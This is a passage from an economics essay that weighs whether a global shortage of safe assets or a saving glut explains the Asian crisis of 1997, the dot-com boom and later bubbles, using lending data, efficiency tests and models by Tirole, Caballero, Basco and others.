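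They found that profits, rent and interest in the United States exceeded investment by more than 8 percent of national output in every year from 1929 to 1985. In 1985, this capital income was 28 percent of output and investment was 16.5 percent. Capital income also exceeded investment in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan every year from 1960 to 1984. Even in Japan, where investment was 28 percent of output in 1984, capital income was 38 percent. If these figures are right, bubbles of Tirole's kind were impossible in all seven countries.

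The interest rate on safe government debt suggests the opposite. American Treasury bills returned an average of 0.3 percent a year after inflation from 1926 to 1986, far below growth. Abel and colleagues attribute the contradiction to risk, using an imaginary economy whose only asset is a fruit tree with a growing but unpredictable harvest. If the harvest grows by an average of 3 percent a year, people discount the future by about 2 percent a year and the yearly swings are around 30 percent, the tree returns 5 percent on average. Yet people are so keen to avoid bad harvests that they would accept minus 4 percent on a safe bond. This economy has no excess capital, since nobody can plant another tree. Real economies are much steadier, and Abel and colleagues concede that risk alone may not explain why safe rates are so low.

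Geerolf (2018), in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, reached a different conclusion with newer data. Part of what the national accounts record as business income is pay for the work of doctors, lawyers and other people who run their own firms, so he counted two-thirds of such income as wages. He also excluded land rents, because investment did not create the land. Abel and colleagues had put these rents at about 5 percent of output, but Geerolf estimates 17 percent for Japan, where land is scarce, which is enough to remove nearly all of Japan's surplus. With both corrections, none of the advanced economies he studied passes the test for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea fail it outright because they invested more than capital earned.

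This does not show that every rich country has too much capital. An economy whose capital income exceeds its investment in some years and falls short in others meets neither condition, so the test is inconclusive. The United States is in this group, and Geerolf calculates that it would count as inefficient only if he had overstated its capital income by a further 3 percent of GDP. South Korea was still catching up with richer countries, and heavy investment is normal at that stage. Geerolf's estimates of land rent also depend on land's share of total assets, so a land bubble would make an economy look overinvested. He checks for this by holding land's share constant after 2000, when house prices took off.

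Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul argue in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies* that the 1989 test relies on strong assumptions about the future, because a past surplus does not guarantee a later one. Using a different test, they still find that the United States does not have too much capital. The evidence for excess capital is therefore fairly good for Japan but weak for the United States, where two of the three crashes began.

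A bubble may not require too much capital. If firms can pledge only part of their future earnings to lenders, capital can earn, for example, 10 percent while savers get 1 percent, and whether a bubble is possible depends on the rate savers get. Caballero models emerging markets this way. But risk can produce the same gap, and because a bubble is also risky, savers who accept 1 percent only because it is safe would not buy one. Rachel and Smith find that the gap between safe rates and the return on capital has widened since the 1980s, which fits either explanation.

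Caballero's later paper, *Risk-centric Macroeconomics and Safe Asset Shortages in the Global Economy* (2018), puts more weight on a shortage of safe assets, of which the United States is the main supplier. This version fits the evidence on interest rates better but explains the dot-com boom less well, because shares in an unprofitable internet company are a poor substitute for a Treasury bond.

### Models of the two American bubbles

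Basco (2014), in *Globalization and financial development*, explains why bubbles would appear in the United States even though its financial markets supply plenty of assets. In his model, a financially developed country cannot have a bubble while it is closed to the world, but bubbles become more likely as it opens up. This supports the idea that foreign demand for assets made the American bubbles possible.

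*Switching bubbles* (Basco, 2016) models a bubble that moves from one asset to another. Firms can borrow only a fraction of the value of the land or other capital they own, so they cannot issue enough bonds for everyone who wants to save. Savers first put the rest of their savings into a worthless asset, which represents dot-com shares. When their mood changes and they doubt that they can resell it, they buy the capital that firms use, which represents housing. Firms must then compete with savers for this capital, so they own less of it and can borrow and invest less. Bonds become even scarcer, which makes the second bubble larger than the first. American data roughly fit the model. During the housing boom, homebuilding soared while other investment declined, and manufacturers had less debt than in the dot-com years, after adjusting for the trend.

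Basco models the consequences of the switch but assumes the switch itself. His dot-com bubble is also pure trading among savers, with no effect on production, which is hard to reconcile with telecoms firms laying too much cable. Tirole's model has a similar problem, because its bubble reduces investment rather than causing overbuilding. In the worked example, investment falls from 37.5 to 25 percent of output. Caballero thought the dot-com boom might have brought benefits to the rest of the economy that made up for the wasted spending.

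Guerron-Quintana, Hirano and Jinnai (2021), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Ups and Downs in Economic Growth*, built a model in which bubbles raise investment, because firms short of cash can sell the bubbly asset to pay for new projects. The model economy switches at random between periods with a bubble and periods without one. They used American GDP growth and stock market value from 1984 to 2017 to estimate when a bubble was likely, and found one from about 1997 to the second quarter of 2001 and another from 2006 to the start of the deep recession in 2008.

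By their estimate, the first bubble left GDP permanently 1.2 percent higher and the second 0.6 percent higher, a total of nearly 2 percent. But the economy would have grown even faster if nobody had ever expected bubbles. People who expect to get rich from a future bubble spend more, work less and invest less today, and the harm this does to growth is greater than the gain from the bubbles themselves.

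The estimated dates are a reason for caution, because the "housing bubble" begins in 2006, when house prices were already starting to fall. The model has only one sector, and Guerron-Quintana and colleagues say they chose the names "IT" and "housing" because of the timing. They report that the results hold if they use house prices instead of share prices. Their estimate also has a gap of about five years between the two bubbles, whereas Caballero would expect the first to have moved elsewhere fairly soon.

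### What would count against the theory

The theory doesn't predict where a bubble will appear, so the sequence from emerging markets to dot-coms, property and gold is weak evidence for it. A sequence of bubbles in art, oil and railways would have fitted equally well. Any serious test has to use the total value of bubbles across markets.

Tirole proposed a test. If a bubble of fixed total size moves between assets, the price of one group should rise when the price of the rest falls. If changes in interest rates drive prices instead, all assets should rise and fall together. He expected to find some of both, and warned that data on the prices or quantities of gold, jewels and paintings were missing. After 2000, share prices fell while house prices rose, which fits the first pattern. In 2008 both fell together, so the total size of the bubble cannot have stayed fixed.

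The asset-shortage theory is also consistent with 2008. With no new bubble to replace the old one, Caballero would predict falling interest rates, low inflation and a slump, and all of these followed. But an ordinary credit crisis has the same results, because banks stop lending and central banks cut rates. Since a bubble raises interest rates, the high real rate at the peak of the technology boom is less of a problem for this version of the excess saving view.

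The theory explains why savers might pay too much for something, but not why the bubble bursts, which has to be explained by debt, banks and policy. In Basco's model the bubble ends when buyers come to doubt it, and in the model of Guerron-Quintana and colleagues it ends by chance. Two years before the 2008 crisis, Caballero even wrote that he expected bubbles that arise from a shortage of assets to be less prone to crashes, barring a strange shock or a policy mistake.

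The best test would be how bubbles respond to the supply of sound assets. If a shortage of these assets causes bubbles, issuing more government bonds should shrink them, but it should have no effect on bubbles caused only by excessive optimism about a technology. The American evidence is mixed. Budget surpluses from 1998 to 2001 made new government debt scarce as the dot-com bubble grew, which fits the shortage explanation. The government then ran deficits, and the extra bonds did not prevent the housing boom. Foreign central banks were buying many more bonds in those years, so the shortage may have persisted anyway. Two episodes are too few to settle the question.

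## The Asian boom and crash of the 1990s

Caballero interpreted the Asian crisis as the end of a bubble that savers had inflated because they lacked better assets to buy. If excess saving caused the crisis, surplus money must have reached the region before 1997 and paid for projects that could not earn enough to repay it. Lending records and company accounts can show whether both happened.

### Who lent, and on what terms

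Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand received a net $40.5 billion of private foreign money in 1994 and $93.0 billion in 1996. In 1997 a net $12.1 billion left. Radelet and Sachs (1998), in *The East Asian Financial Crisis*, put this swing of $105 billion at about 11 percent of the five countries' GDP. They give these figures, in billions of dollars (those for 1997 are estimates from January 1998):

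| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net private inflow | 40.5 | 77.4 | 93.0 | −12.1 |
| From commercial banks | 24.0 | 49.5 | 55.5 | −21.3 |
| From other private lenders | 4.2 | 12.4 | 18.4 | 13.7 |
| Into shares | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.1 | −11.6 |
| Direct investment in businesses | 4.7 | 4.9 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Current account | −24.6 | −41.3 | −54.9 | −26.0 |

Banks account for almost three-quarters of the swing. Direct investment, in which foreign firms build or buy businesses, hardly changed.

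Much of the inflow did not pay for local investment. In 1996 the five countries together invested $54.9 billion more than they saved, which is their current account deficit. The other $38 billion or so of the inflow went back out, as central banks added $18.3 billion to their reserves and residents sent about $19.6 billion abroad, including unrecorded flows. The net inflow was therefore about two-fifths smaller than the amount foreigners put in.

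The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, collects figures on lending by nationality. Japan's Ministry of Finance, in *International Claims by Nationality of Reporting Banks (on Selected Asian Countries)*, used them to compare June 1994 with June 1997 for four of the five countries, in billions of dollars:

| Borrower | Japanese banks | British, French and German banks | American banks | All foreign banks |
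|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 14.0 → 23.7 | 12.1 → 26.9 | 4.8 → 10.0 | 47.8 → 103.4 |
| Thailand | 20.7 → 37.7 | 7.4 → 15.5 | 2.6 → 4.0 | 36.5 → 69.4 |
| Indonesia | 16.7 → 23.2 | 6.4 → 14.7 | 2.4 → 4.6 | 30.9 → 58.7 |
| Malaysia | 5.6 → 10.5 | 4.3 → 10.7 | 1.6 → 2.4 | 13.9 → 28.8 |

Japanese banks were the largest group of lenders at the start. Their share then fell in all four countries, though they still held more than half of the debt in Thailand in 1997. Of the $131 billion increase, Japanese banks supplied about $38 billion, and British, French and German banks together supplied about as much. The Independent, reporting on the BIS figures, described European banks as the most aggressive lenders to the region in the first half of 1997. The Philippines, which the ministry's table omits, owed foreign banks only $14.1 billion.

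Most of this debt was in dollars and fell due quickly. At the end of 1996, the share due within a year ranged from 50 percent in Malaysia to 67 percent in South Korea. In mid-1997, South Korea owed foreign banks $70.2 billion in short-term debt and had $34.1 billion in reserves. Thailand owed $45.6 billion against reserves of $31.4 billion, and Indonesia owed $34.7 billion against $20.3 billion. Malaysia and the Philippines had more reserves than short-term bank debt.

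The main borrowers also differed by country. Banks owed about two-thirds of South Korea's foreign bank debt, while private companies outside banking owed about two-thirds of Indonesia's. Few borrowers had insured themselves against a fall in their currency, because governments had kept exchange rates nearly fixed to the dollar or let them slip by small, predictable amounts. A Thai finance company that borrowed $100 million when a dollar cost 25 baht, and lent the money locally in baht, owed 2.5 billion baht. At the end of 1997, when a dollar cost about 47 baht, it owed about 4.7 billion, but its local borrowers still owed it the same number of baht.

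Low returns in Japan gave banks a reason to lend abroad. The economist Barry Bosworth, commenting on the work of Radelet and Sachs, noted that a bank could take deposits at 1 percent in Japan and lend at 10 percent in South Korea. On a one-year loan in won, the lender would profit unless the won fell by more than about 8 percent against the yen. The yen was also falling against the dollar, from 85 in June 1995 to 127 in April 1997, so anyone who borrowed in yen to lend in dollars gained on the exchange rate as well.

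But credit was expensive within the borrowing countries. According to the BIS's *68th Annual Report*, short-term interest rates after inflation averaged around 5 percent or more in Indonesia, South Korea, the Philippines and Thailand in the first half of the 1990s. Lenders may have been escaping low returns at home, but the lending boom also depended on local borrowers who expected to earn more than they paid in interest.

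### What the money built

A common measure of how well a country invests is the incremental capital-output ratio, which is investment as a share of GDP divided by the growth rate of GDP. A country that invests 40 percent of its GDP and grows by 8 percent has a ratio of 5, meaning that each extra dollar of yearly output took $5 of investment. A rising ratio suggests that new projects are yielding less. Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (1999), in *What caused the Asian currency and financial crisis?*, compared two periods for nine economies. The last column gives each economy's current account balance in 1996 as a percentage of GDP:

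| | Ratio, 1987–92 | Ratio, 1993–96 | Current account, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 3.4 | 5.1 | −8.5 |
| South Korea | 3.8 | 4.9 | −4.8 |
| Malaysia | 3.7 | 4.8 | −3.7 |
| Indonesia | 4.0 | 3.8 | −3.3 |
| Philippines | 6.0 | 5.5 | −4.7 |
| Hong Kong | 3.7 | 6.1 | −2.4 |
| Taiwan | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Singapore | 3.6 | 4.0 | 16.3 |
| China | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

The ratio rose sharply in Thailand, South Korea and Malaysia, which supports the case for overinvestment. But it rose just as sharply in Hong Kong and Taiwan, which escaped the worst of the crisis, and fell in Indonesia, which suffered most. Using slightly different years, Radelet and Sachs found a small rise in Indonesia, but they also found that Chile's ratio rose from 2.9 to 4.4 without a crisis.

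The measure is crude for other reasons. A factory may take years to reach full production, and each new machine normally adds less output than the last. A brief slowdown also raises the ratio. In 1996 alone, Thailand's ratio was about 7.6, because growth had dropped to 5.5 percent while investment stayed near 42 percent of GDP.

Evidence from individual firms is stronger, especially in South Korea. Its thirty largest conglomerates, known as chaebol, had debts averaging 333 percent of their shareholders' equity at the end of 1996, compared with about 100 percent for American firms. Corsetti and colleagues report that twenty of the thirty earned less on their capital than it cost them. Hanbo, a steelmaker that went bankrupt in January 1997 with debts of $5.8 billion, earned a return of 1.7 percent in 1996, when bank loans cost as much as 12 percent. The chaebol had put most of their money into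 manufacturing, and some of those markets were oversupplied. World semiconductor prices may have fallen as much as 80 percent in 1996. South Korea exported 19 percent more goods that year, but their average price fell 13 percent.

Foreign money alone cannot explain these poor returns, since South Korean industrial companies had earned less than the cost of their debt as early as 1987. But foreign loans let the chaebol keep expanding for longer.

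In Thailand the excess was in property. Thai property shares rose fivefold between 1990 and 1993, then lost almost three-quarters of their value by the end of 1996. Foreign bank lending was still accelerating during much of that decline, so lenders were not simply chasing rising prices. The price of good office space in Bangkok barely moved between late 1992 and the end of 1996, then dropped by more than a quarter in six months. About 15 percent of Bangkok's offices were empty in 1997, so the trouble looks more like overbuilding than a bubble in building prices.

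Indonesia showed few signs of either. Office prices in Jakarta were about the same in mid-1997 as in mid-1993, and share prices rose steadily until after Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate. About 10 percent of Jakarta's offices were empty, which suggests some overbuilding, but not nearly enough to explain the depth of the collapse.

### Loans that someone else might repay

One explanation for the bad lending is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Paul Krugman argued that Asian banks and finance companies borrowed abroad with implied government guarantees, and Corsetti and colleagues built a model based on a similar argument.

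Suppose the owners of a finance company put in $5 million and borrow $95 million at 6 percent, so they will owe $100.7 million in a year. A safe project would turn the $100 million into $108 million and leave them $7.3 million. A risky project has an even chance of paying $130 million or $70 million. If it succeeds, the owners keep $29.3 million. If it fails, they lose their $5 million and the lenders bear the rest of the loss. The risky project leaves the owners about $14.7 million on average, so they choose it, even though its average total return is $8 million lower than the safe project's.

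Lenders who expected to bear the losses would refuse to finance the project. To get back $100.7 million on average, they would have to charge $131.4 million if it succeeded, which is more than it would pay. But if they expected the government or the IMF to repay them, they would lend at 6 percent, and the project would go ahead.

*Fundamental Determinants of the Asian Crisis* (Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini, 2001) traces the consequences for a whole country. Firms cover the losses on bad projects with more foreign loans, so the current account deficit grows. Eventually foreign lenders stop lending, and the government has to take over the debts. Investors expect it to print money to pay for the rescue, so they sell the currency before that happens. This would explain how governments with balanced budgets could suffer a currency crisis. The cost of rescuing the banks did not appear in any budget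 beforehand. In early 1998 the IMF's Stanley Fischer put it at 15 percent of GDP for several of the countries, and by early 1999 unofficial estimates were 20 to 30 percent.

There is direct evidence that borrowers had reason to expect help. South Korea let no chaebol fail in the ten years before Hanbo collapsed. In 1994 Indonesia's finance ministry publicly ruled out a default by any state bank. At the end of 1995, 17 percent of Indonesian state banks' loans were bad, compared with 5 percent at private banks. This comparison is imperfect evidence because officials also told state banks where to lend. Glick (1998) notes in *Thoughts on the Origins of the Asia Crisis* that the South Korean government directed almost half of commercial bank lending even after privatising the banks.

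Radelet and Sachs doubt that foreign lenders were counting on a rescue. They point out that between mid-1995 and mid-1997, interest rates on loans to emerging markets fell relative to safe rates, and credit ratings for the five governments were stable or improving. The falling rates are weak evidence, since a lender who expects a rescue has no reason to charge more for risk. Their better evidence is that foreigners put $12.1 billion into the five countries' shares in 1996, though nobody had promised to rescue shareholders, and lent heavily to Indonesian companies that had little prospect of a government rescue. Radelet and Sachs think lenders expected fast growth to continue. Guarantees probably explain loans to South Korean and Thai banks better than loans to Indonesian companies.

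### A run that anyone could start

Radelet and Sachs argue that the crisis was mainly a panic, much like a bank run. They distinguish a borrower who can never repay from one who could eventually repay but has no cash today.

Suppose a company owes $100 million, of which $60 million is due now and the rest in a year with 10 percent interest. Its project will pay $130 million in a year but would sell for only $50 million today. If new lenders provide the $60 million at 10 percent, the company will owe $110 million in a year and can pay everyone. But if no bank will lend more than $5 million, the company needs twelve banks. A bank that expects the other eleven to refuse will refuse too, since it would lose its money when the company failed. The company then defaults, creditors recover half of what they are owed, and every bank that refused feels it was right. The project is sound in both cases,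 which differ only in what the banks expect of one another.

A government's central bank can stop a run on debts owed in its own currency by creating the money to pay them, but the Bank of Thailand could not create dollars to pay debts owed in dollars.

Radelet and Sachs tested the idea by estimating which conditions made a crisis more likely, using data on 22 emerging markets from 1994 to 1997 that included nine crises. Short-term debt to foreign banks averaged 1.82 times reserves in the crisis cases, compared with 0.99 in the others. Total foreign debt was similar, at 2.31 and 2.17 times reserves. Bank lending to the private sector had grown by 17 percent of GDP over three years in the crisis cases, compared with 4 percent in the others. Neither corruption nor the current account deficit was a statistically significant predictor of a crisis.

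These results fit a panic better than general overborrowing. They are also evidence against using net flows to explain the crisis, since the current account predicted crises less well than short-term debt did. However, five of the nine crises occurred in one region in one year, so they are not independent cases. Short-term debt may also be partly a symptom of trouble, since lenders who are already worried can insist on shorter loans.

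The way the South Korean run ended supports Radelet and Sachs. The won kept falling after the IMF announced a $57 billion package in early December 1997. It began to stabilise only after 24 December, when the IMF sped up its payments and pushed for creditors to renew their loans together. That is the remedy one would expect for a failure of coordination among creditors.

Thailand fits the panic explanation less well. Its central bank spent about 500 billion baht, or $19.3 billion, to keep 91 finance companies afloat in 1996 and early 1997, and expected to recover at most a fifth of it. If companies can never return four-fifths of their rescue money, they are insolvent even if lenders still trust them. The Thai crisis therefore began with real losses on property, while Indonesia's looks much more like a panic that spread from abroad. South Korea had both problems, because its banks had lent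 to failing chaebol and borrowed far more short-term dollars than the country held.

Corsetti and colleagues disagree with the panic explanation less than the debate suggests. In an outline published the year before their longer paper of the same title, Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (1998) wrote that the two explanations were compatible. They accept that panic made the collapse worse than the underlying problems warranted, but insist that the problems came first.

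### Opening the banks before anyone could supervise them

Guarantees and unstable lending were nothing new in the 1990s, so neither explains why the crisis came when it did. Furman and Stiglitz (1998) argue in *Economic Crises* that the important change was rapid financial liberalisation without proper supervision. East Asian governments let more institutions lend, and let them borrow abroad, before regulators could monitor them.

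Indonesia had 74 private banks in 1988 and 206 in 1994. In 1992 Thailand created the Bangkok International Banking Facility, which allowed many more institutions to borrow and lend in foreign currencies. By 1995 the foreign debts of Thai banks and finance companies had passed 28 percent of GDP. South Korea gave its banks easier access to short-term foreign loans, and their foreign debts more than doubled relative to GDP between 1993 and mid-1997. In the Philippines the foreign debts of banks rose from 8.8 to 21 percent of GDP in eighteen months.

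The countries that escaped the crisis offer some support. China and Vietnam had not opened their financial systems, so little short-term money had come in. Taiwan also restricted capital flows, according to Bosworth. Hong Kong and Singapore were open but supervised their banks better. Bad loans made up an estimated 14 percent of China's lending, yet it had no currency crisis. Bad lending seems to have led to a crash only where foreigners could withdraw their money quickly.

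Furman and Stiglitz describe a cause as something that makes a crisis more likely, without making it inevitable. They also warn against listing every possible contributor when one is enough. In their view, Thailand's property boom could explain its crisis without any appeal to corruption or weak institutions, because property booms are always followed by busts. That explanation is too simple, because weak finance companies made the property loans, but the warning against treating every Asian weakness as a cause is useful.

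Liberalisation also explains why low returns in Japan affected Thailand and South Korea more than China, but it cannot explain why foreign banks wanted to lend so much once they were allowed to. The explanation for that must be optimism about Asia, confidence in guarantees, or a surplus of money to invest.

### Whether there was a surplus before 1997

Bernanke's saving glut cannot have been the source of the surplus capital before the Asian crisis, because developing countries were net borrowers until then. The crisis helped cause most of the glut he described, so the earlier money must have come from elsewhere.

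Japan is the obvious candidate for the source of the excess capital. Its share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, its economy stagnated, and its banks had little reason to lend at home. Japan and the countries that later formed the euro area both had current account surpluses in 1996, so these rich economies did have surplus saving before the crisis, and both regions lent heavily to Asia.

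Interest rates on loans to emerging markets also suggest that lenders were competing to lend. These rates fell relative to safe rates as lending grew, whereas they should have risen if only Asian demand for loans had changed. But they would also have fallen if lenders had come to think Asia was safer, and the credit ratings suggest that many did.

Several facts weaken the case for a worldwide surplus of capital. Real interest rates were still high outside Japan, and inflation-linked bonds in Britain and Canada yielded about twice as much in 1996 as in 2004. Japan's low rates therefore look like the result of a local slump, and a slump that discourages firms from investing is closer to a shortage of investment than a glut of saving. Japanese banks also provided less than a third of the new lending to the four countries, and European banks can expand their lending by borrowing, even without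 surplus savings.

Third, Japanese and North American banks reduced their lending to emerging Asia in the second half of 1997, while European banks continued to add to theirs, though more selectively (BIS 1998). Yet Japan's surplus nearly doubled between 1996 and 2000. A surplus may encourage banks to lend abroad, but Japan's evidently did not keep its banks lending to Asia.

In *Bubbles and Capital Flow Volatility* (Caballero and Krishnamurthy, 2005), the shortage of good assets is inside the emerging economy, so this version of the theory does not need a foreign surplus. As in Caballero's own sketch, savers respond by sending their money abroad or buying local land. In the model, land produces nothing, and its price rises at the economy's growth rate until, by chance, nobody wants it.

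Suppose the economy grows by 8 percent a year, foreign bonds pay 3 percent, and the chance of a crash in any year is 4 percent. Land then has a 96 percent chance of returning 8 percent and a 4 percent chance of losing all its value. Its average return is about 3.7 percent, so savers who care only about average returns will buy some. If the chance of a crash rises to 5 percent, the average return drops to 2.6 percent and they will prefer foreign bonds.

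While the bubble lasts, investment rises because older savers sell land to younger ones for foreign currency, which firms need to import equipment. If the bubble bursts, the young keep their foreign currency and firms can use only what they and their bankers had set aside abroad, which is usually too little. A banker with foreign currency in a crash can save a valuable project, but receives less than the project is worth because the firm can pledge only part of its earnings. Bankers therefore prefer to hold land. Caballero and Krishnamurthy conclude that governments should require banks to hold more foreign currency, or issue reliable bonds that savers can hold instead of land.

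The model reproduces a boom followed by falling credit and investment and a reversal of capital flows, and the paper cites South-East Asia in the mid-1990s as an example. But the model leaves out the foreign banks that supplied most of the money, because it assumes that foreigners do not lend against local projects. It also predicts that a bubble will keep savings at home, whereas residents of the five countries sent about $20 billion abroad in 1996. Jakarta also had no land boom before the crash.

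The excess-capital explanation fits the aftermath of the crash better. Caballero and Krishnamurthy, like Caballero in his sketch, attribute the surge in demand for American assets from the late 1990s to the crash of the bubbles in emerging markets. The timing is at least possible, since American technology shares kept rising for more than two years after Thailand let the baht fall.

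## The dot-com and telecoms boom

American technology shares were already rising before the Asian crisis, and they rose much faster after it. The Nasdaq index stood at about 750 at the end of 1994 and 1,440 at the end of June 1997, two days before Thailand gave up its fixed exchange rate. It peaked just above 5,000 in March 2000. Supporters of the excess saving view attribute much of the later rise to money that investors no longer wanted to put into emerging markets.

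### The case that displaced capital fed the boom

When developing countries stop borrowing and start lending, other countries have to borrow more. Bernanke argues that rising share prices led the United States to do so between 1996 and early 2000. New technology and secure property rights attracted foreign investors, who helped push up American shares and the dollar. Americans felt richer and saved less, the strong dollar made imports cheap, and firms that expected high profits invested more. By 1999 American households' wealth was 6.2 times their income, compared with an average of 4.8 since 1960.

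Caballero goes further and conjectures that savers fleeing the emerging-market crashes helped inflate the dot-com bubble. Kraay and Ventura (2005), in *The Dot-Com Bubble, the Bush Deficits, and the US Current Account*, accept that there was a bubble but argue that its collapse produced the apparent glut of saving. They say foreigners financed the American deficit by buying shares before 2000 and government debt afterwards, as savers replaced one with the other.

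### What foreigners bought

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2001), the agency that compiles the American balance of payments, recorded these flows, in billions of dollars:

| | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total foreign inflow | 466 | 586 | 759 | 504 | 814 | 1,024 |
| Foreign governments | 110 | 127 | 19 | −20 | 44 | 38 |
| Direct investment in businesses | 58 | 87 | 106 | 178 | 301 | 288 |
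| Treasury bonds, private buyers | 100 | 155 | 146 | 49 | −20 | −53 |
| Other bonds and shares, private buyers | 96 | 130 | 198 | 218 | 344 | 486 |
| American purchases of foreign assets | 352 | 414 | 488 | 360 | 437 | 581 |
| Current account deficit | 110 | 121 | 140 | 217 | 324 | 445 |

(Bank loans, other private loans and currency account for the rest of the inflow. Later revisions lowered the deficit for 2000.)

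The American deficit widened mainly after 1997, as the excess saving view predicts. But foreign governments, whose reserve buying is central to explanations of the following decade, supplied only $61 billion over 1998–2000, when the deficits totalled $986 billion. Private investors supplied nearly all the money, and they sold Treasury bonds while buying companies, shares and corporate bonds.

The timing fits poorly with Caballero's conjecture. If it were right, large sums should have moved from the crisis countries to the United States in 1998, but total inflows to the United States fell by a third that year. Private foreign investors also bought far fewer Treasury bonds, so the money was not simply held in Treasuries before moving into shares. In early October 1998, fifteen months after the baht fell, the Nasdaq was slightly below its June 1997 level. Over the next seventeen months, it rose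 to three and a half times its October level.

Most of the buyers were European. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on Foreign Holdings of U.S. Long-Term Securities* (2002) puts European holdings of American shares at $994 billion at the end of March 2000, out of a foreign total of $1,709 billion. Asians held $260 billion, more than half of it Japanese, and China held about $1 billion. The report assigns shares to the location of the custodian bank, so some of those credited to London or Zurich belonged to people elsewhere. The European Union also supplied $220 billion of direct investment in 1999, roughly three-quarters of the total, according to *Foreign Direct Investment in the United States*.

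Europe as a whole had little surplus saving to send to the United States, since the euro area's current account was in deficit by 2000. The Association of Corporate Treasurers (2000) warned that the area was paying for its American purchases by borrowing, taking in short-term money and selling assets elsewhere, and doubted that this could last. Some purchases required no cash. When BP bought the American oil company Amoco in 1998, it paid with its own shares, so statisticians recorded a large investment in the United States and an equally large American purchase of foreign shares.

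Asian surpluses could still have reached Wall Street through Europe, if Asians lent to Europeans who bought American shares. Current account figures cannot show whether this happened, and they are also incomplete. On Bernanke's figures, the American deficit rose by $293 billion between 1996 and 2000. Developing countries' balances improved by $222 billion, while other rich countries' balances worsened by $80 billion. The remaining $151 billion, about half of the rise, appears in Bernanke's table only as a statistical discrepancy, so nobody knows which countries supplied it.

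### How much the foreign money mattered

Foreigners owned about 7 percent of American shares at the peak. According to revised totals in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on Foreign Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2004), the market value of American shares and mutual funds rose by $16.9 trillion between the end of 1994 and March 2000. Growth in foreign holdings accounted for about 8 percent of that increase, and much of that growth came from rising prices rather than new purchases. The total counts both mutual funds and the shares they own, so the true proportion was somewhat higher. However, even a small group of buyers can move prices if other owners are reluctant to sell.

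Foreign buying also continued after prices began to fall. Net foreign purchases of American shares rose from $99 billion in 1999 to a record $172 billion in 2000, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Transactions* (2001), and about half of the 2000 total came in the second half of the year, when the Nasdaq was falling. Foreigners bought another $258 billion between March 2000 and June 2002, but their holdings shrank to $1,395 billion, which implies a loss of about $570 billion, or a third of their peak holdings. Inflows of this size did not stop prices from falling, so they are unlikely to have been the main reason prices rose.

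Foreign money had a bigger role in the bond market. Foreigners' holdings of corporate bonds rose from $276 billion to $703 billion between the two surveys, which accounted for about a fifth of that market's growth. But the Bureau of Economic Analysis says foreigners moved into high-grade bonds in 2000, whereas many of the new telecoms companies could sell only junk bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default.

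The companies at the centre of the boom raised much of their money at home. American venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, invested about $8 billion in 1995 and about $105 billion in 2000. Most of that money came from American pension funds, university endowments and other institutions. Roughly 850 companies went public in 1999 and 2000, raising about $130 billion. Their shares rose by an average of about 65 percent on the first day of trading. Telecoms companies raised far more, borrowing most of the more than $500 billion they spent on networks in the five years after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1996.

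The American financial system could therefore have funded the start-ups' spending on its own. The excess saving view fits the telecoms companies better, because they needed so much money and foreigners were buying so many corporate bonds. But a foreigner who bought a safe bond could help a risky borrower only indirectly, by leaving American investors to look for higher returns elsewhere.

### High interest rates in a supposed glut

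If the world had too much saving, lenders should have accepted low returns, but the ten-year real rate was 4.3 percent in March 2000. The newness of inflation-linked bonds explains part of that, but short-term real rates were also high, above 3 percent in the late 1990s. High rates together with a large inflow suggest that expected profits were drawing money into the United States. *The International Investment Position of the United States at Yearend 1998* likewise attributes that year's record inflows into companies and their securities to steady American growth, low inflation and higher long-term interest rates than other countries offered. According to The Northern Miner's *Global capital flows*, the IMF calculated that the United States attracted 64 percent of the world's net capital exports in 2000, compared with about 35 percent in 1992–97.

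Bernanke's reply is that share prices did the adjusting in those years, and interest rates did so only after 2000. A standard formula shows what this requires. The price of a share is

P = D / (r + p − g),

where D is next year's dividend, r is the real interest rate, p is the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding shares, and g is the expected growth of dividends. Suppose a share will pay $3, r is 3 percent, p is 4 percent and g is 2 percent. The share is worth 3 / 0.05, or $60. There are several ways to make it worth more:

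| What changes | r | p | g | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 4% | 2% | $60 |
| Extra saving lowers all returns | 2% | 4% | 2% | $75 |
| Extra saving goes only into shares | 3% | 2% | 2% | $100 |
| Investors expect faster growth, and interest rates rise | 4% | 4% | 4.5% | $86 |

A general glut of saving would produce the pattern in the second row, but interest rates were high in 2000, so a glut can't be the complete explanation. Bernanke's reply works only if something like the third row happened, in which savers come to prefer shares to bonds. Private foreign investors did sell Treasury bonds while they bought shares. But investors who expected American profits to soar would have done the same, so the switch doesn't show that they were trying to save more.

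Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of extra saving from that of a greater desire to invest in America. Savers with extra money who no longer wanted bonds could have bought shares in any country. American share prices rose by 21 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, compared with 8 percent in the other major markets, according to Kraay and Ventura. Investors evidently thought the United States was special. Bernanke himself attributes the inflow of capital to both causes.

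Extra saving abroad and stronger demand for capital can operate together, so a high interest rate does not rule out extra saving. In the two-region example used earlier, if West wants to invest $80 billion more, the rate rises from 4 to 5 percent and East lends it $40 billion. If East also decides to save $40 billion more, the rate rises only to 4.5 percent and East lends $60 billion. The extra saving enlarges West's deficit, but the rate still rises because West wants to invest more. The most plausible reading of 1996–2000 seems to be that optimism about American companies started the boom and kept it going, while surpluses abroad made it cheaper to finance and the American deficit larger.

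### A bubble that creates the glut

Kraay and Ventura answer the interest-rate objection differently, because in their model, as in Tirole's, a bubble raises interest rates while it lasts. Savers can hold productive capital, government debt, or shares in "bubbly" firms that own nothing and will never pay a dividend. Entrepreneurs earn high returns in their own firms, but everyone else has to invest in firms that other people run and loses much of the return to the cost of supervising those people.

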